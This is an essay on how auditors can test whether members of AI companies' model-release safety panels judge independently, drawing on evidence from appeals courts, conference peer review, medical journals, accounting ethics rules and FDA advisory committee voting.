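When AI companies release a major new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model's tests, their results and its safeguards. The company may also mention in the card that a group such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the findings. Readers can check whether the tests covered the released version and whether outside evaluators raised doubts that the company played down. If the card includes dates, they can also estimate how long the reviewers had to read the results. A release one day after the last test would have left little time, though the reviewers might have followed the testing for weeks.

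System cards are not designed to show who opened which file, what each reviewer wrote or when each one signed. If the company in the invented case published both the summary and the full report, readers might notice that the 12% should have been 21%, but they would not see that four of the five reviewers had opened only the summary.

An internal auditor can get the logs, drafts and messages and interview the people involved. But by PCAOB standards, the auditor is less objective if they report to the executive whose panel they are testing.

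For each release, a company could publish how many signatories opened the full report before signing, how many asked for changes, and whether anyone other than the lead examined the test transcripts. These figures would contain no information about how to misuse the model. Readers would have to trust the company's counts unless an auditor with access to the logs had checked them.

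## What can votes and deliberate tests reveal that documents cannot?

Logs and comments can show that a reviewer opened a report and responded to it, but not whether she would have objected to a dangerous model that the lead reviewer had approved. Votes give some evidence of this if reviewers sometimes disagree, but if they never do, the auditor has to test them.

### Twenty unanimous approvals

Suppose a five-member panel has unanimously approved 20 releases in a row. The models may all have been obviously safe, or the members may have studied hard cases separately and agreed. Four members may have copied the lead member. The panel may also have settled its objections before voting, as when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee asked for more data before its final review.

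An auditor can calculate how likely this record is under different explanations. If each member would object to 10% of releases and all five judge separately, the probability of 100 approvals is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. If the other four always copy the lead, the record depends only on her 20 approvals, and its probability is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The record is therefore about 4,600 times as likely if the four copy her.

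The evidence is far weaker if each member would object to only 1% of releases.

| Each member's objection rate | Probability if all judge separately | Probability if four copy the lead | Unanimous approvals needed to make copying 20 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00003 | 0.12 | 8 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.82 | 75 |

An auditor who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would be almost certain of copying if he assumed the 10% rate, but only 69% sure if he assumed the 1% rate. He can't determine from the votes which rate to use, because nobody objected.

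Even knowing how often members object might not be enough to tell whether they judge independently. If all five would object to the same 10% of releases because they notice the same problems, the probability of 20 unanimous approvals is 0.12, the same as if four of them had copied the fifth.

### Judges who agree in public

Unanimous votes can hide disagreement in courts too. US appeals courts usually decide cases in panels of three, and a judge who disagrees can publish a dissent. Fischman (2007), in *Decision-Making Under a Norm of Consensus*, studied 1,892 asylum cases from one of these courts. The judges were unanimous in 95% of them, but he estimated that they had agreed from the start in only about 49%. When they compromised, they settled on the minority's position about a third of the time.

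Fischman could not see the judges' first opinions, so he inferred them from how each judge's votes varied with the colleagues on the panel. His model places judges and cases on the same line, judges by how readily they favour asylum seekers and cases by how strong the claim is. In the model, a dissent leaves both the dissenter and the majority worse off. A judge in the minority gives way if she cares less about the case than about avoiding a dissent. A majority with weak preferences may also give way to a determined colleague.

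In the model, judges' estimated reluctance to dissent was about twice as large as the distance between the typical Democratic and Republican appointee. Judge Reinhardt voted for asylum 62% of the time, but would have done so an estimated 92% of the time if his vote alone had decided the case. In a later version, *Estimating Preferences of Circuit Judges* (2011), Fischman concluded that a different panel could have decided roughly half of the cases the other way.

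Under the model's assumptions, each judge had a view and sometimes gave it up, so these judges were not necessarily copying. Five reviewers on a safety panel could likewise each form a real judgement and still vote unanimously, but the votes would not show their doubts.

An AI company could hardly use this method on its own panel. The method depends on a computer having assigned judges to cases at random. Otherwise, a judge might vote differently with different colleagues only because different panels heard different kinds of cases. A company usually has the same few reviewers for every release and perhaps a few dozen decisions. If nobody has ever dissented, the votes also have no variation for the model to explain.

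In *The Value of Information in the Court*, Iaryczower and Shum (2012) tried to separate US Supreme Court justices' biases from the quality of their information. In their model, each justice receives an imperfect signal of which side the law favours and has her own threshold for ruling against the defendant. Well-informed justices tend to vote together because their signals reflect the same answer. They estimated that the facts of the case overturned a justice's initial leaning 44% of the time. Hansen and colleagues later reproduced these calculations but questioned how robust the results were.

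The method cannot separate bias from information for a single decision-maker. It also assumes that justices' votes are independent once the right answer is fixed, which means it assumes that no justice copies another. If an auditor applied the model to a five-person panel whose members all copied the lead, their perfect agreement would make them look extremely well informed.

In *Can Words Get in the Way?*, Iaryczower, Shi and Shum (2016) relaxed that assumption by letting judges talk before they vote. A judge in this model may vote against her own information because of what she infers from her colleagues. With this change, many combinations of preferences, information and conversation fit the same votes, so the researchers could estimate only a range of possibilities. Safety reviewers also talk before they vote, so an auditor who had only their votes would face the same uncertainty.

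### Whose view prevails

An auditor can learn much more if each reviewer writes down a view before hearing the others. The auditor can then compare these first views with the final votes and count how often the outcome matched each reviewer's first view when the reviewers disagreed.

Suppose the first views differed in eight of the 20 reviews, and the final decision matched the lead's first view all eight times. This could happen even if the lead had no special influence. If the majority's first view prevails, three of the five members match the decision after a 3–2 split and four after a 4–1 split. Such a member might therefore match it 70% of the time, and would match all eight decisions in about 6% of such records. The auditor should look hardest at reviews where the lead began in the minority. If she did so three times and the others adopted her view each time, majority rule can't explain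 the result.

She may still have persuaded them with evidence. The others had good reason to change their minds if she pointed to a test transcript they had overlooked, but deference is more likely if she only repeated her conclusion. The auditor therefore needs to know why each person changed position as well as how often.

Influence of this kind can differ greatly from formal voting power, which is the power the rules give each vote. When any member can block a release, all five have equal formal power, even if four never use it. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes between 1997 and 2005 on one US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory panel, where outside experts vote on medical devices. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even in meetings where everyone voted at once. Fischman (2015) found that each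 colleague's vote made an appeals judge roughly 40 percentage points more likely to vote the same way in almost every type of case.

Counting how often reviewers change their minds misses any influence on them before they gave their first views. If all five reviewers read the lead's summary and recommendation before writing anything, they may agree with her from the start, and the auditor will find no disagreements to count.

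A change in voting procedure can also expose copying, but votes may change for other reasons too. In 2007 the FDA's committees switched from voting one after another to voting simultaneously. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings, reports that the share of unanimous votes fell from around 45% to 26%. The transcripts showed that members also discussed a wider range of topics after the switch. This accounted for most of the fall, so an end to later voters copying earlier ones could explain only the rest.

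Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the same change to estimate copying directly. In their model, about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but they did so in only 9% of sequential votes. The second figure is lower because many experts who would have deferred already agreed with the earlier votes.

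### Giving the same material to a second panel

A company can also ask a second panel to review the same material without seeing the first panel's decision. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same random 10% of submitted papers, and neither committee knew about the other (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

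The committees reached different decisions on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have differed on 35%. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes a similar result from the conference's 2014 experiment.

On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. Anyone who saw only one committee's votes would have thought the case was much clearer than it was.

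Many of the other disagreements were less serious. The organisers asked the chairs of committees that had disagreed to explain why, and 48% of those who replied called the paper a borderline case with no real dispute. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, a task closer to safety review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

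Discussion barely increased agreement between the two committees. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first received the reviews and 0.586 at the end. If discussion had mainly helped reviewers recognise a paper's merits, the scores would probably have converged more.

Having a second panel review the same releases could help estimate how often individual safety reviewers object, which unanimous votes don't show. If the second panel's members write their views separately and each objects to about 10% of the releases that the first panel approved, the first panel's 20 unanimous approvals start to look suspicious. But the second panel's members may object more freely because they won't have to answer for a delayed launch. And if both panels work from the same report, neither will see what the evaluators left out.

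Agreement between the panels doesn't show that the five members of the first panel each made their own judgement, because a good lead working alone might reach the same answer. The auditor should compare the problems each member of both panels found, as well as the two decisions.

### Taking the lead out

A more direct test is to remove the lead from some reviews chosen at random. These should be about as difficult on average as the reviews she attends, while the ones she happens to miss may not be.

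The company can keep the protection of her review during the test. She can read the full report as usual, write down her findings, and keep them from the others until all four have finished. The auditor then counts how many of her serious findings the others also made. If she repeatedly finds problems that all four missed, the panel depends on her, even though the signatures suggest otherwise.

A few such reviews provide little evidence. Even if each of the four would object to 10% of releases, there is a 12% chance that none of them would object in five reviews. People may also read more carefully when they know that nobody else will do it for them, so the four may do better in the test than when she is there.

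### Planting a flaw

The auditor can also put a known error into the review material and see who notices. If four reviewers work separately and each would catch the error 70% of the time, all four will miss it by chance in only 0.8% of trials (0.3⁴). Approval from all four with no mention of the error would be strong evidence that they hadn't examined that part of the material.

This depends on each reviewer having a 70% chance of catching the flaw. If the chance were only 30%, four independent reviewers would all miss it in 24% of trials, so a shared miss would provide little evidence of copying.

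Medical journals provide some evidence on how often reviewers catch errors. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a trial in which reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, received different kinds of training or none. Each reviewer was sent three papers, each with nine major planted errors. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine, depending on the paper, or about 30%. Training made little difference. Over 60% of reviewers noticed biased randomisation, the error they caught most often, so the catch rate for one kind of flaw can't be used to estimate the rate for another.

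These reviewers worked alone, so they had nobody to copy. An auditor who assumed that competent people catch most errors could easily have accused them of not reading.

Counting the errors a reviewer finds can also be unfair to a good reviewer. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one scientist recalled reviewing a BMJ paper without knowing that the editor had planted eight errors in it. He listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look further if the journal wanted more. He would have scored three out of eight, although his review gave the editor enough reason to reject the paper. A safety audit should therefore record whether the reviewer would have stopped the release, as well as how many flaws she listed.

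Which errors reviewers catch can show what they read. If they catch an arithmetic error in the two-page summary but miss a contradiction on page 140 of the full report, they probably relied on the summary. The auditor can also give each reviewer a copy with a different error. If the head of security reports an error that appears only in the lead's copy, he learned of it from her or from someone she told.

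The auditor needs the lead's help to measure how much the reviewers defer to her. The reviewers receive several flawed reports, and a coin toss decides which reports carry her recommendation to approve. If they catch 60% of the flaws in reports without her recommendation and 20% in reports with it, the difficulty of the flaws can't explain the gap. The reports without her recommendation also provide a baseline catch rate, so the auditor doesn't need to guess one in advance.

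### Rehearsals on past cases

All these tests take time. The NeurIPS experiment increased the conference's reviewing workload by about 10%, and the organisers had to recruit more people. An AI company may have only a handful of major releases a year and few people qualified to review them. With a second panel, more people also see the company's unpublished security weaknesses, or results that could help someone build a weapon. Former panel members or outside evaluators who already have access could fill some of the places.

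Testing colleagues without telling them may also damage trust. The NeurIPS organisers did not tell their committees about the experiment, but an ethics board approved it, and they had warned in the call for papers that they would run experiments on the review process. A company could similarly announce that it will test its panels during the year without saying when.

The most serious risk is that a planted flaw affects a real decision. Someone might forget to remove a false test result, and executives or a regulator might then rely on it. A reviewer who finds a real danger might also assume it is another test and wait for someone to confirm it. Neither risk seems worth taking with a model about to go on sale when the company could test reviewers on an old case instead.

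*Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* shows how to prepare such a rehearsal. The researchers put ten deliberate errors into each of five papers published in the journal *Neurology*, with permission from the journal and the papers' authors. They chose papers several years old so that the trainee doctors reviewing them were unlikely to have read them. An AI company could do the same with reports on models it released before the current reviewers joined, and tell everyone that the decision is an exercise.

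Reviewers who know they are in a rehearsal may read more carefully than usual, or less carefully because nothing depends on the result. Their catch rate may be a poor guide to how they behave before a launch. The comparison between reports with and without the lead's recommendation should be less distorted, since reviewers know in both cases that it is an exercise. Some may still trust the lead less if they suspect a trick.

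Rehearsals also make up for the small number of releases. Four old reports with five planted flaws each would give every reviewer 20 chances to catch one. If those chances were independent, a reviewer who catches only 30% of flaws would miss all 20 less than once in 1,000 times. But a reviewer who is ill or busy one week may miss all five flaws in that week's report, so the auditor should spread the four rehearsals over the year.

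## Should the people who designed a review process be barred from reviewing under it?

If reviewers miss most of the planted flaws in a rehearsal, they may have read carelessly. The company may also have designed its review process badly, for example by giving them two days to read 180 pages or never showing them the test transcripts. A panel member who designed that process has a reason to blame the reviewers. She would be doing self-review, which means judging one's own work or a process one designed. Several professions restrict self-review, but a safety panel that excludes the designer may lose the person who understands the tests best.

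Suppose the safety researcher who leads the hypothetical five-member panel also wrote the company's safety framework. She chose the virology tasks for testing models and decided that a model needs extra safeguards if it completes at least 25% of them. A new model completes 21%.

The argument for excluding the designer begins with her influence over what the panel sees. The report presents 21% as a pass, but if the tasks were unrealistically hard, that score could be alarming. Someone on the panel therefore has to ask whether the tasks and the threshold were right.

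If the designer of the review process chose the wrong tasks, she made a mistake, and the company may have released earlier models under the same faulty rule. She could resist this conclusion without being dishonest, because she had reasons for choosing those tasks and will probably still find them convincing when someone questions her choice.

Her colleagues could notice the problem, but they are likely to treat her as the authority on what the rules mean, especially if the rules are vague. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often define their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and give no measurable conditions. A panel that has to decide whether a risk is "severe" will naturally ask the person who chose the word.

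A ban would mainly stop her from voting on whether her own work was good enough. The panel would still use her tests, and her colleagues might defer to her even if she only advised them.

### Policy writers, test builders and team leaders

A company that wants to exclude designers has to decide who counts as one. Someone who wrote the policy has a conflict of interest when the panel considers whether a threshold is too high, whether a rule covers an unusual model, or whether to make an exception. The conflict is much smaller when the rule is clear and the panel only has to apply it.

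Someone who built an evaluation has a conflict of interest in judging whether a low score is reliable, because she would rather believe that the test works. But she may have no wish for the model to be released, and might even be pleased when her test finds a problem.

The head of the team that trained the model has the most serious conflict. He would be judging his own work, and if his bonus and reputation depend on the launch, he also lacks independence of interest. The company can usually bar him from voting on that model without losing anyone who understands the evaluations. In a small company, one person may do all three jobs.

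### How other professions handle self-review

*The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, 2026) reproduces the 2025 edition of an ethics code that the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes for accountants worldwide. The code defines a self-review threat as the threat that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment made", or of earlier work, when relying on it for a current judgement. The earlier judgement or work may be the accountant's own or that of someone else in the same organisation.

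By that definition, every employee on an AI release panel faces some self-review threat, because they all rely on tests that colleagues built. The code would not automatically disqualify them. An accountant has to decide whether a threat is at an acceptable level by asking what a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude from the same facts. If the threat is too great, she must remove its cause, apply safeguards that reduce it enough, or give up the work.

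The code treats excessive trust in other people as a separate problem, which it calls a familiarity threat. This arises when a long or close relationship makes an accountant "too accepting of their work". The four colleagues who defer to the safety researcher are closer to this position, and all of them may face a familiarity threat even if none helped to write the framework.

US law is stricter with the auditors of public companies. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars a firm from auditing a company while providing it with any of eight listed services, including "financial information systems design and implementation". Without this ban, a firm that designed a company's accounting system would have to check figures produced by its own work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can add services to the list and grant case-by-case exemptions if they serve the public interest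 and are consistent with protecting investors.

The ban in section 201 applies while the firm is the company's auditor, but other parts of the act set limits in years. Under section 203, the partner who leads a company's audit and the partner who reviews it must both step down after five years in a row. Section 108 requires that most of the trustees who oversee the body that sets accounting standards have no association with an audit firm while they serve or in the two years before. The remaining trustees can come straight from the firms, so the body can draw on recent experience without giving auditors control.

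The Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets the standards for auditing US government programmes. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the GAO had amended them to limit the non-audit services that accountants could provide to government agencies, with prohibitions similar to those in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Auditors of federal, state and local programmes now use GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), which took effect for performance audits beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

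Computer security has rules closer to the situation of a team leader whose model is under review. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems called *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Under one of them, CA-2, independent assessors must not assess their own work. According to the copy of CA-2 at myctrl.tools, they can come from another part of the same organisation, and the official who authorises the system decides how much independence the risk requires. That official also considers whether the system's owners helped to hire the assessors or could influence them.

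SPARTA, a guide to protecting spacecraft from cyberattacks, has a stricter sample requirement based on the same control. Assessors must not report to the managers who run the system, and must not have helped build, install or operate it. Under a rule like this, the head of the team that trained an AI model could not assess it, but a safety researcher from another department might qualify.

Most of these rules restrict people from judging what they built, and apply less to people who use a method they wrote. Section 201 wouldn't stop an audit partner from using a manual she had written for her own firm, because the services it lists are those provided to the company under audit. A safety researcher who applies her own clear threshold to another team's model is in a similar position. If the panel has to decide whether the threshold or the tests were good enough, she is more like an auditor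 checking an accounting system she designed.

### What a panel loses without its designer

One objection to a ban is that few people understand the tests. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, a Tech Policy Press article, that most researchers who could evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. Inside one company, perhaps three people understand the virology evaluation in detail, and one of them built it.

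This is a good reason to keep the designer available, but a weaker reason to give her a vote. If nobody else on the panel understands a test, the panel has only one judgement on it whether or not she votes. The company could train a second person, hire an outside expert or, as a last resort, make an exception and publish its reasons. The PCAOB can grant exemptions, which is a precedent for the last option, but an exception the company grants itself deserves more suspicion than one from a regulator.

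The designer also knows the weak points of her tests. She may know, for example, that the tasks leave out an important laboratory step, or that scores rise sharply when a model gets more attempts. She can tell the panel this without voting, but she may be less forthcoming once a release depends on it. The company can ask her to list a test's known weaknesses when she finishes it, before anyone knows how a model has scored.

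A ban may also achieve nothing if the panel still depends on the designer's judgement. If the remaining four reviewers don't understand the tests, they will ask her to brief them, and may then approve whatever she considers safe.

Much depends on the other reviewers, as an invented example shows. Suppose the designer misses 5% of dangerous results in the report but 80% of serious faults in her own tests, while each of the other four reviewers misses 50% of the dangerous results and 70% of the faults. Any voting member can block a release, and one person's miss doesn't make another's more likely unless the others follow the designer.

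| Arrangement | Dangerous results missed | Faults in the tests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Designer votes and the others follow her | 5% | 80% |
| Designer votes and the others judge separately | 0.3% | 19% |
| Designer is barred and the others judge separately | 6% | 24% |
| Designer is barred but the others rely on her briefing | 5% | 80% |
| Designer gives evidence without a vote and the others judge separately | 0.3% | 19% |

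When any member can block a release, the designer's vote can only add an objection, so barring her helps only if the other four then do more of their own reviewing. If they used to follow her and now read for themselves, the panel misses 24% of faults in the tests instead of 80%, and misses only slightly more of the dangerous results. If they were already judging separately, barring her makes the panel worse at finding both faults and dangerous results.

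The last row assumes that the panel acts on every problem the designer reports, and that her evidence doesn't make the others less careful. In that case, her evidence is worth as much as her vote. Under majority voting, the argument for taking away her vote is stronger, because she could help outvote a colleague who objects to her tests.

### Four ways to limit the designer's role

An auditor can easily check compliance with a full ban by comparing the names on the panel with the names of the people who wrote the policy or built the tests. But a full ban also removes people who have no conflict over the question under review. Over time, good reviewers might refuse to help write the rules because they would lose their places on the panel. A full ban makes most sense for the head of the team whose model is under review, and it need only cover that model.

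A company could instead impose a waiting period, such as the two years in section 108. A waiting period suits people who have moved to another job, but AI policies change quickly. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy after nine months, so a two-year wait would have kept its authors from ever deciding a release under it. A test may also stay in use longer than two years, and its builder would then be allowed to judge its results. The waiting period would address the conflict better if it started when the company retired the test or rule, rather than when the designer changed jobs.

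The designer could also act as a witness. She would explain the tests, answer questions and report her concerns, but the other reviewers would decide. They would still have most of her knowledge, and an auditor could see from the record what she told them. If she also recommends a decision, this arrangement does little to stop them from deferring to her, so she should limit her evidence to how the tests work and where they might fail.

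A reviewer can recuse herself, or step aside because of a conflict of interest, from a single question. In the invented case, the other four panel members would first vote on whether the virology tests were good enough to support any decision. If they said yes, the safety researcher would join them in voting on whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Two votes take longer, but a single vote on release combines a question about her work with one about the model. She would also step aside when the panel considered an exception to her rule or investigated whether the process had failed.

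Someone who wrote a policy probably needs to step aside only on individual questions. Someone who built an important test should usually be a witness rather than a reviewer when the panel considers that test, because its results are hard to separate from its quality. Both arrangements depend on someone else deciding when there is a conflict, since designers who are sure of their own fairness may see no need to step aside.

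The designer should not control the review record either. NIST warns that people with privileged access to a system who are also being audited may obstruct the audit or change its records. It describes giving control of the logs to a smaller group and requiring two people to approve any deletion. Organisations can rotate the approvers to reduce the risk of collusion. The designer of a safety review may need to read everything in the system, but does not need permission to delete a colleague's objection.

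### Company officers who write their own rules

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the rules and also made release decisions under them, although the board had to approve the changes. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has a similar double role with the company's capability thresholds.

A company can hardly bar its chief executive from major decisions because she helped write the policy, but it can have someone else judge whether the policy is adequate. A board that approves the policy may provide this judgement, but only if the directors examine the thresholds themselves instead of relying on the officers who proposed them.

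Officers who both write the rules and review models under them can also change a rule when a model is about to break it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Unless a company logs its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. A company could reduce the risk of officers changing a rule to pass a model by judging each model under the rules in force when its review began, unless the new rules are stricter.

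Barring the designers of a review process from reviewing under it would not have helped with OpenAI's Astra model, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity before publishing any safeguards for that level. Whoever writes those safeguards will know which ones OpenAI has already used for Astra and will have a reason to call them sufficient.

### A federal review designed with the companies

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering a working group of technology executives and government officials, which would develop options for letting the government examine new AI models before release. Hatheway objected that a group "co-designed with the companies being reviewed" would not be independent enough, and that the review might have no power to block a release.

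Under one option, intelligence and cybersecurity officials, rather than the companies, would have overseen the reviews. Barring company staff from the panel would therefore not have addressed the main problem, which was that the companies could influence the tests and standards the officials would use.

Section 108 of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests a better remedy, because it limits who controls the writing of the rules. Officials should consult AI companies, which know a great deal about how their models fail. But the government could require that most members of the group writing the rules have no current or recent ties to an AI company. Hatheway wants to go further and create a network of independent research institutes with their own computing power and stable funding. This would also increase the supply of qualified reviewers, though probably not for several years.

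### Paul Christiano's recusal

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Later, as a government adviser, he worked on evaluating leading models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The OpenAI Foundation has now appointed him to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can delay releases. Like the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, he will be a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's business.

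He remains a senior adviser at CAISI. According to a footnote to the announcement, he will recuse himself as "a Senior Technical Advisor" from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal covers his government job but not OpenAI's decisions on the SSC, where recusal from OpenAI matters would leave him with little to do.

Christiano's government recusal covers all model evaluations. If it covered only OpenAI, he could still evaluate a competitor's model while serving on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. But CAISI loses his help with evaluations, which are a large part of the experience for which the foundation chose him.

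The announcement lists no recusal for his work on the SSC. His former job at OpenAI is probably a small concern, since he left in 2021 and even a two-year waiting period would have ended long ago. He did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. But helping to develop a general method gives him much less of a stake in a release than training the model or building its tests would.

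His work at CAISI could create a more direct conflict. Hatheway reports that CAISI has a testing agreement with OpenAI, so the SSC may receive results from government tests that Christiano helped design. If the committee had to decide whether such a test was good enough, he would be reviewing his own work. He could explain the test and leave that decision to the other members, then vote with them on the release.

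## How should a panel form and record its judgements?

Panel members with no conflicts of interest may still defer to one person's judgement. Rules for how members read, discuss and vote can make this less likely. The best evidence on such rules comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose advisory committees changed their voting procedure in 2007 and publish full transcripts of their meetings.

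### Why the FDA stopped voting in turn

The FDA asks advisory committees for advice on its hardest decisions about drugs and medical devices. A committee usually has about 11 members, most of them outside experts. They hear from the manufacturer and FDA staff, discuss the evidence, and vote on the agency's questions. Their advice isn't binding, but according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, the FDA follows 82% of majority recommendations and 97% of unanimous ones. Unanimity therefore influences the FDA's decisions, even if some members only went along with the rest.

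Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one after another. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, studied the last two and a half years of this procedure, covering 13 meetings, 38 questions and 737 votes. The vote was unanimous on 17 of the questions.

Some panel members have openly followed their colleagues. At a 2003 meeting about a lung drug, one member thought everyone should answer no to a question, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". In 2005 another member changed his vote from no to yes because his colleagues had voiced the same reservation, which left no votes against in the official count. Few people announce such changes, so transcripts can't show how common they were.

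FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) explains why the agency switched to simultaneous voting. Early votes might influence later ones, perhaps subconsciously, and remarks during the vote might sway members or change what the question meant. Under the new procedure, the chair first draws out every member's views. Members then vote at the same time without further discussion, someone reads their names and votes into the record, and they can explain their votes afterwards. *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2015) reports that members voted by raising their hands at first and moved to electronic voting some months later.

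Simultaneous voting protects independence of judgement only during the vote itself. By then, members have already heard one another's arguments and often their conclusions.

### Copying or a narrower discussion?

Newham and Midjord analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs between 1996 and 2014. They built a model to estimate how much of the fall in unanimous votes after the switch came from less copying. In the model, each expert forms a private impression of the drug that is right about 80% of the time. Some experts rely only on that impression, and others also weigh the votes they have heard.

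Newham and Midjord estimate that members copied in 9% of sequential votes. Even this much copying could make committees look far more united. In their simulation of questions with evenly balanced prior odds, 25% of sequential votes were unanimous, compared with 9% of simultaneous ones.

Their model seems to assume that members were equally well informed under both procedures. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* casts doubt on this by attributing just over half of the fall in unanimity to wider discussion. After the switch to simultaneous voting, members also shared speaking time more equally, and the share of questions they put to one another by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Tian Heong Chan, one of the researchers, suggests in Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* that people who expect to hear everyone explain their votes have less reason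 to question one another beforehand. Some of what looks like copying in the older votes may therefore reflect narrower discussion, but simultaneous voting would help with either problem.

The committees' advice may also have improved. Manufacturers later withdrew, for safety or effectiveness reasons, 6 of the 70 drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved before the switch, and 5 of the 145 after it. Of the drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, 14 of 43 from before the switch later needed one, compared with 6 of 68 from after it. Greater strictness doesn't explain these differences, since the committees recommended 67% of drugs before the switch and 72% after.

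The difference in boxed warnings remained significant when the researchers allowed for newer drugs having had less time on the market. The difference in withdrawals did not, and it rests on only 11 drugs, so Chan goes too far when he calls simultaneous decisions "more than twice as effective". The study also had no control group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. The line between the periods before and after simultaneous voting may also be blurred, because *Blind Voting and PMA Advisory Panels* (Gibbs and Gibbs, 2018) dates the device panels' move to simultaneous blind voting to 2010. Still, the rule adds almost no burden, so a release panel doesn't need much proof to adopt it.

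### Writing down a view before the discussion

A panel can protect independent judgement by having each member write down a view before hearing the others. The FDA committees don't do this, so their votes aren't evidence of how well it works. According to Urfalino and Costa, the agency wants experts to arrive undecided and would regard an opinion formed in advance as a possible bias. Members who have written down a view may indeed defend it for too long.

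A numerical score could make it easier for reviewers to change position. In 1992 an Institute of Medicine committee considered having FDA advisers vote on a scale from one to nine to show how strongly they held their views. The committee preferred yes-or-no votes because they forced members to resolve their uncertainty and gave the agency clear advice. A release panel can use a scale for first views and a yes-or-no vote at the end.

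Discussion can correct errors, but it can also spread them. If the general counsel thinks a worrying score came from the version customers will use, an engineer can tell her it came from a version without safeguards. If the lead reviewer misremembers a figure, however, four people may believe her. Urfalino and Costa describe the FDA's aim as getting members to share their reasons while each reaches a separate judgement. Recording members' views before the discussion also helps an auditor trace errors later. A mistake that appears in only one member's first view but in everyone's final reasons probably spread during the meeting.

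FDA officials have disagreed about whether advisory committees should vote. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* reports that Commissioner Califf proposed moving from "gladiator votes" on a single question towards discussion. *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that other officials argued that votes make a committee's deliberations clearer. A company that must either release a model or hold it back will need a clear answer, but the answer is more useful if the panel records its discussion too.

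### Who speaks last, and who reads what

If the lead reviewer speaks last, the others have to explain their views before hearing hers. The evidence for this rule is indirect and comes from the seating study, in which later speakers on an FDA device panel more often ended up in the minority. Early speakers may set the terms of the discussion and win people over, in which case a lead who speaks last would have less influence.

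That is a disadvantage when only she has noticed a serious flaw. She should therefore answer factual questions throughout the meeting and hold back only her recommendation. Any flaw she has found will already be described in her written first view.

Access to raw evidence keeps panel members from depending on a single account of the tests. FDA committees receive briefing material from both the manufacturer and the agency, so they can compare two accounts of the same trials. A release panel that receives only its own company's report can't make that comparison, so its members need the test transcripts or a second analysis by people who didn't run the tests. They also need to know how the evaluators designed the tests. When an FDA committee considered the Lap-Band, a weight-loss device, some members warned that a two-year trial was too short because complications often appeared after about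 ten years.

If the report names the people responsible for each part, an auditor knows whom to question. Naming people doesn't make them independent, but if two people are named for each part and both read it for themselves, the panel has two judgements on every part.

### Conditional votes and written dissent

In February 2005 an FDA committee voted 17 to 15 to let the painkiller Vioxx return to the market. Four of the 17 attached conditions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. By Urfalino and Costa's count, the result was 13 yes, 15 no and 4 votes for something the FDA hadn't asked about. This was the only one of the 38 results that counting such votes separately would have changed, mainly because most of the others weren't close.

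Release panels will probably face the same problem, since a reviewer might approve a model only if the company adds a safeguard. The panel should then add that condition to the question and vote again, which the FDA guidance also allows. Otherwise the company could count a conditional yes as approval and leave out the safeguard.

Abstentions rose from 0.5% to 4% of votes after the FDA's reform, perhaps because members could no longer give a hesitant yes. A panel should decide in advance whether an abstention holds up a release.

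Recording dissent keeps the company from losing an independent judgement, though it doesn't make a judgement independent. Urfalino and Costa found that FDA panel members often voted without giving a reason, and that those who gave one usually mentioned a single point. The FDA can still consult a transcript of 300 to 500 pages, but a company panel probably won't have one. Each member should therefore write down what she examined, which doubts remain and what result would change her vote. Members who approve should do this too, because a busy reviewer would have a reason not to dissent if only dissenters had to write.

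### Critics and new members

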